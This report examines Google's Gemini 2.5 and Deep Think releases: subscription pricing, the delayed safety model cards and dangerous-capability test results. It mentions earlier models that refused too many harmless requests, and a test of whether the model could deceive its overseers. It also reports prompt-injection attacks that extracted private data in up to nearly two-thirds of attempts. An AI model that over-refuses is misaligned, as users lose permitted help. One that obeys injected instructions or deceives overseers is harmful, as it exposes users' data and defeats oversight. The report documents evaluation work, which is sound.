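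TechSpot thought the Ultra subscription was poor value. Many of its features already existed in cheaper plans or would soon reach them, so subscribers were "essentially paying to beta test". Storage and YouTube Premium were available separately, and customers couldn't easily tell what the higher usage limits were worth. Access to the strongest reasoning Google offered the public cost about $3,000 a year. Running benchmarks was also very awkward for independent testers, because they had to use an app with a daily limit.

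The best argument for the price is the cost of computing. Running several long lines of reasoning takes far more computing than producing one short answer, and Google couldn't have offered that to hundreds of millions of free users. Starting with a small group also lets a company find problems before a wider release.

Subscribers would still have been better off with the option to buy Deep Think separately. Its high running costs justify charging for it or limiting its use, but they don't justify making someone who wants help with a proof also buy 30 terabytes of storage. Google could have charged by the token, as it did for Pro.

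### Later versions and lower prices

Google also held back the next version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, for safety testing. In mid-November 2025 it said the mode needed extra time, according to 9to5Google, and it released it to Ultra subscribers on 4 December. Answers usually took a few minutes. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reported a score of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 34.8% in August. The mode scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

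Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes a major upgrade in 2026 that raised those scores to 48.4% and 84.6%. The upgraded model also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, giving subscribers their first model that could match the previous summer's result, though by then the solutions had been public for months. Selected researchers and companies could use Deep Think through the API for the first time.

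At I/O 2026, Google (2026) cut the price of its top plan from $250 to $200 and added a $100 version of Ultra with lower usage limits and 20 terabytes of storage. TechSpot had worried that Ultra would instead push up prices across the industry. Google also replaced daily prompt limits in the Gemini app with limits based on computing power, so a hard question uses more of the allowance than an easy one.

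By November 2026, subscribers to the $100 plan could use Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model. Keverenge (2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*) reported that Google first gave the model to a select group of cybersecurity defenders, then opened it to subscribers, paying developers and businesses about two weeks later.

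## What did Google disclose about safety, and when?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. Twenty-two days later, it published a short model card, a document that describes a model, its limits and its safety tests. The card did not include results from Google's tests for dangerous capabilities, which Google published on 28 April, almost five weeks after the release.

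| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases 2.5 Pro as an experimental model, with no model card |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that safety documents are "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and adds results for dangerous capabilities |
| 9 May | Google revises the card to cover the May version of Pro |
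| 17 June | 2.5 Pro reaches general availability |
| By 18 June | Google publishes the full technical report |
| 1 August | Google releases Deep Think and its model card on the same day |
| 29 August | Sixty UK lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its promises |

Google probably published the technical report together with the stable models. The report includes leaderboard data from 16 June, and a saved copy of Google's file dates from 18 June, though Fortune later dated the report to late June.

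### The April card and its revision

Google's April model card was seven pages long, and most of it covered training and benchmarks. The safety results were five scores from automated tests, each given only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often on text requests, but readers couldn't tell how often either model broke them. Google also admitted that the model refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

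The main omission was the results of tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for testing its strongest models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Google listed the tests in the card and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". Some press reports said the card didn't mention the framework, but a copy saved on 19 April does mention it, so either those reports were wrong or Google added the line within three days.

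Experts complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 safety report left out key results (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

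The version of the card on Google's own site, dated 9 May, has the missing results and different scores for the March model. It reports an improvement of 7.0 points on text requests, up from 3.6 in the April card, and 0.8 points on requests with images, down from 4.2. Google attributed the changes to improvements in its tests. Improving the tests was reasonable, but it means that the few numbers in the April card were a poor guide to how safe the model was.

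Google also changed a sentence about timing. In April it wrote that it had carried out a range of evaluations "prior to release", and the list that followed included the framework tests. The May version omits "prior to release" and puts the framework tests in a separate sentence. This may just be editing, but it leaves open whether Google ran those tests before 25 March.

### Did Google break its promises?

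In July 2023, Google joined other AI companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, promising to publish a report for each significant public release of a model "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Within days of the launch, the newsletter Transformer argued that Google had broken its promises and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

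The White House commitments also specified what a report should contain. The April card met little of this, and the June report met most of it:

| Promised content | April card | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities | Five automated scores, nothing on dangerous capabilities | Detailed results |
| Significant limitations | A short, general list | More detail, including weaknesses in security |
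| Effects on society, such as bias | Nothing | Some results, including differences by skin tone |
| Results of adversarial testing | Mentioned, without results | Success rates for automated attacks |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered, whether "current industry frontier" meant the best models of July 2023 or the best at the time of release. Pro was far ahead of the 2023 models, and Google's launch post presented it as the leader in 2025.

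Google's defence was that the model was experimental. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google uses experimental releases to put out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that the model card would come with the production launch. The defence is weak because access was not limited to a few testers. Days earlier, as TIME pointed out, Google had opened the model to all its free users to get it "into more people's hands asap". Google also began charging developers for a preview version on 4 April, 12 days before it published the card. The White House promise covered "public releases", and this was one by any ordinary meaning.

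The charge is weaker on timing. The passages that critics quote from the White House and Seoul commitments don't set a deadline for publication, so a report that arrives three weeks late doesn't clearly violate them. But the delay defeats much of the commitments' purpose because, as Transformer argued, when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can only check their behaviour through what they publish.

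The Seoul commitments were stricter about testing. Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said Google had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model, mainly of whether it follows content rules. The spokesperson didn't mention the framework tests. In the May card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may therefore have relied partly on the 2.0 results when it released 2.5.

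Google also didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government had tested the model. It told TIME only in August that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been among the testers. The institute received the model after the public release, so Google's statement, though true, doesn't address the complaint about what happened before 25 March.

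Google's record in this period was poor, but so were some of its competitors'. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published a report alongside o3 and o4-mini but none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Critics found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. By late August, xAI still hadn't published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

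### The lawmakers' letter

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accused the company of violating "the spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating its promise to explain the role of governments. PauseAI added that no report up to June had stated whether governments were involved. That claim is slightly too strong, because Google says in the June report that it brings in "a government body" to test models with major new capabilities, though it doesn't name the body or say when it tested 2.5 Pro.

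On 29 August the group published an open letter with the signatures of 60 members of the UK parliament, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported. The letter asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
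- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for all future releases
- name the outside testers and governments involved, and say when they did their tests.

Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The first request would have settled the argument over the word "experimental" by preventing Google from using a label to postpone its report. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google partly because DeepMind is based in London, and that other companies had apparently broken their promises too.

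### What the tests for dangerous capabilities found

The Frontier Safety Framework covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; and deception by the model. In each area Google defines one or more critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes its successors are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

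According to the Gemini Team's technical report, 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level but passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it makes major attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google tested this with 48 hacking challenges, and the hard ones were at the level of an experienced professional.

| Version of 2.5 Pro | Easy challenges solved (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
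|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| May | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| June report | 7 | 14 | 6 |

For the June figures, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. The model solved six out of 12 under this rule, and would have been much less reliable with a single attempt at each. In a separate set of challenges that tested whether the model could carry out attacks by itself, it solved only one of the 13 hardest.

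The March version had already crossed the alert threshold, but people had been using it for weeks before Google told them. Google thought a new version might reach the critical level within "the next few months". It promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards, but didn't say what the safeguards were.

To test the model's ability to do AI research, Google used five tasks that take a human expert several hours, such as making a training program run faster. The model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert ones, and it beat the experts on two tasks. It didn't reach the alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance because, it said, short, self-contained tasks are unusually easy for AI. That is plausible, since a real research project lasts months and depends on a lot of background knowledge. Google had no dedicated test for a second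 critical level, at which a model would greatly speed up AI progress, and wrote only that Pro had "likely" not reached it.

Google tested Pro for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks using multiple-choice questions and longer questions whose answers were assessed by experts. Pro showed more knowledge than earlier Gemini models and gave detailed technical answers, some of which were potentially usable. It couldn't consistently get someone through the most difficult stages of making a weapon, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Google's own longer questions didn't cover chemistry, which it left to outside testers.

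Google also found that the model wasn't capable enough at deceiving its overseers to seriously undermine human control.

### Who tested it from outside

The outside testers in the Gemini Team's report examined the 05-06 preview, which Google released six weeks after the first version in March. They didn't examine the final model. The report doesn't describe any outside tests of the March version, but there may have been some, because Google's model card mentioned "third party external testers" before the May version came out.

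The groups had several weeks with the model, chose their own methods and could turn the safety filters down. Google paid them for their time, and its own experts then rated how serious the findings were. The report doesn't name the groups, but Google later told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the testers.

The testers found the model markedly better at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their findings on weapons were more reassuring, because its answers were accurate but too general to act on. One group looked at threats to democracy and at radicalisation, but the report gives no results for either. This is a weakness because Google had no equivalent tests, so outsiders have no Google figures to use instead.

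Google hadn't arranged any outside testing of Flash.

### Flash and the content rules

The Gemini Team compared both Flash models with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because the baseline is the same, the scores also show how 2.5 Flash did against 2.0 Flash:

| Change in rule violations since 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| English text | −12.7% | −8.2% |
| Text in other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% |
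| Requests with images | +5.2% | +6.4% |

2.5 Flash broke the rules more often than its predecessor on all three tests, most clearly in languages other than English. Google attributes this to training the 2.5 models to help more, because the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. Staff who reviewed the violations found that most were false alarms or not serious. The violations came mainly from requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, usually for creative writing.

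The helpfulness scores support this. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 13.2% worse than 1.5 Flash at following instructions, and 2.5 Flash was 13.6% better. The trade-off may well have been worthwhile, but only Google has seen the answers its staff judged harmless.

### Was it the "most secure model family"?

At I/O, Google called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family". This referred partly to protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The Gemini Team tried three types of automated attack on simulated conversations and measured how often each extracted private information.

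| Model | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 63.8% |

The claim is accurate as a comparison with Google's earlier models. Google had added training against these attacks, and the improvement is large. The one exception is that the small 2.0 Flash-Lite resisted one of the attacks better than 2.5 Pro did, which Google attributed to Flash-Lite being less capable.

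Both models were still insecure. The best attack worked more than half the time on Flash and nearly two-thirds of the time on Pro, so letting Pro read email and send replies unsupervised would have been a serious risk. The figures don't show whether Gemini was safer than its rivals, because Google tested only its own models.

### Deep Think reached a second alert threshold

The most serious finding of the launch was in Deep Think's model card. Google DeepMind reported that the mode had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, at which a model substantially increases the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

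The assessment relied mainly on 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside. They estimated that at some stages Deep Think would help an attacker substantially more than web searches would. Google stressed that an attacker would still need specialist skills and restricted materials. In interim results, outside testers also found that Deep Think gave inconsistent answers with errors that only an expert would notice.

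Google released the mode with extra safeguards. It blocked dangerous answers, monitored use with automated checks and human reviewers, and could disable the accounts of people who misused it. Google's internal safety council reviewed a written argument that these measures were sufficient, but the company didn't publish the argument. Some outside testing was still under way at launch.

Deep Think also remained above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved four of the 12 hard challenges, doing better than Pro on the same set. Pro had solved six on the earlier set, but Google had made some of the challenges more realistic and harder since June. On the AI research tasks, Deep Think averaged 0.96, where 1 is a good human solution, which was still below Google's alert threshold. The March version of Pro had averaged 0.73.

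These results make the ten-week wait for Deep Think look sensible, since Google found a possible danger and added safeguards before subscribers got access.

### Later releases

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind wrote a separate report on the model's Frontier Safety Framework tests. A saved copy of the report dates from 19 November, the day after the model's release. Google also published an ordinary model card, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google's frontier safety page now has full safety reports, and the model cards summarise them.

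It is harder to check how promptly Google has published every card since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists them together, but many of the dates are for the latest update, which can come long after first publication. Google has continued to disclose the cyberattack warning. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.
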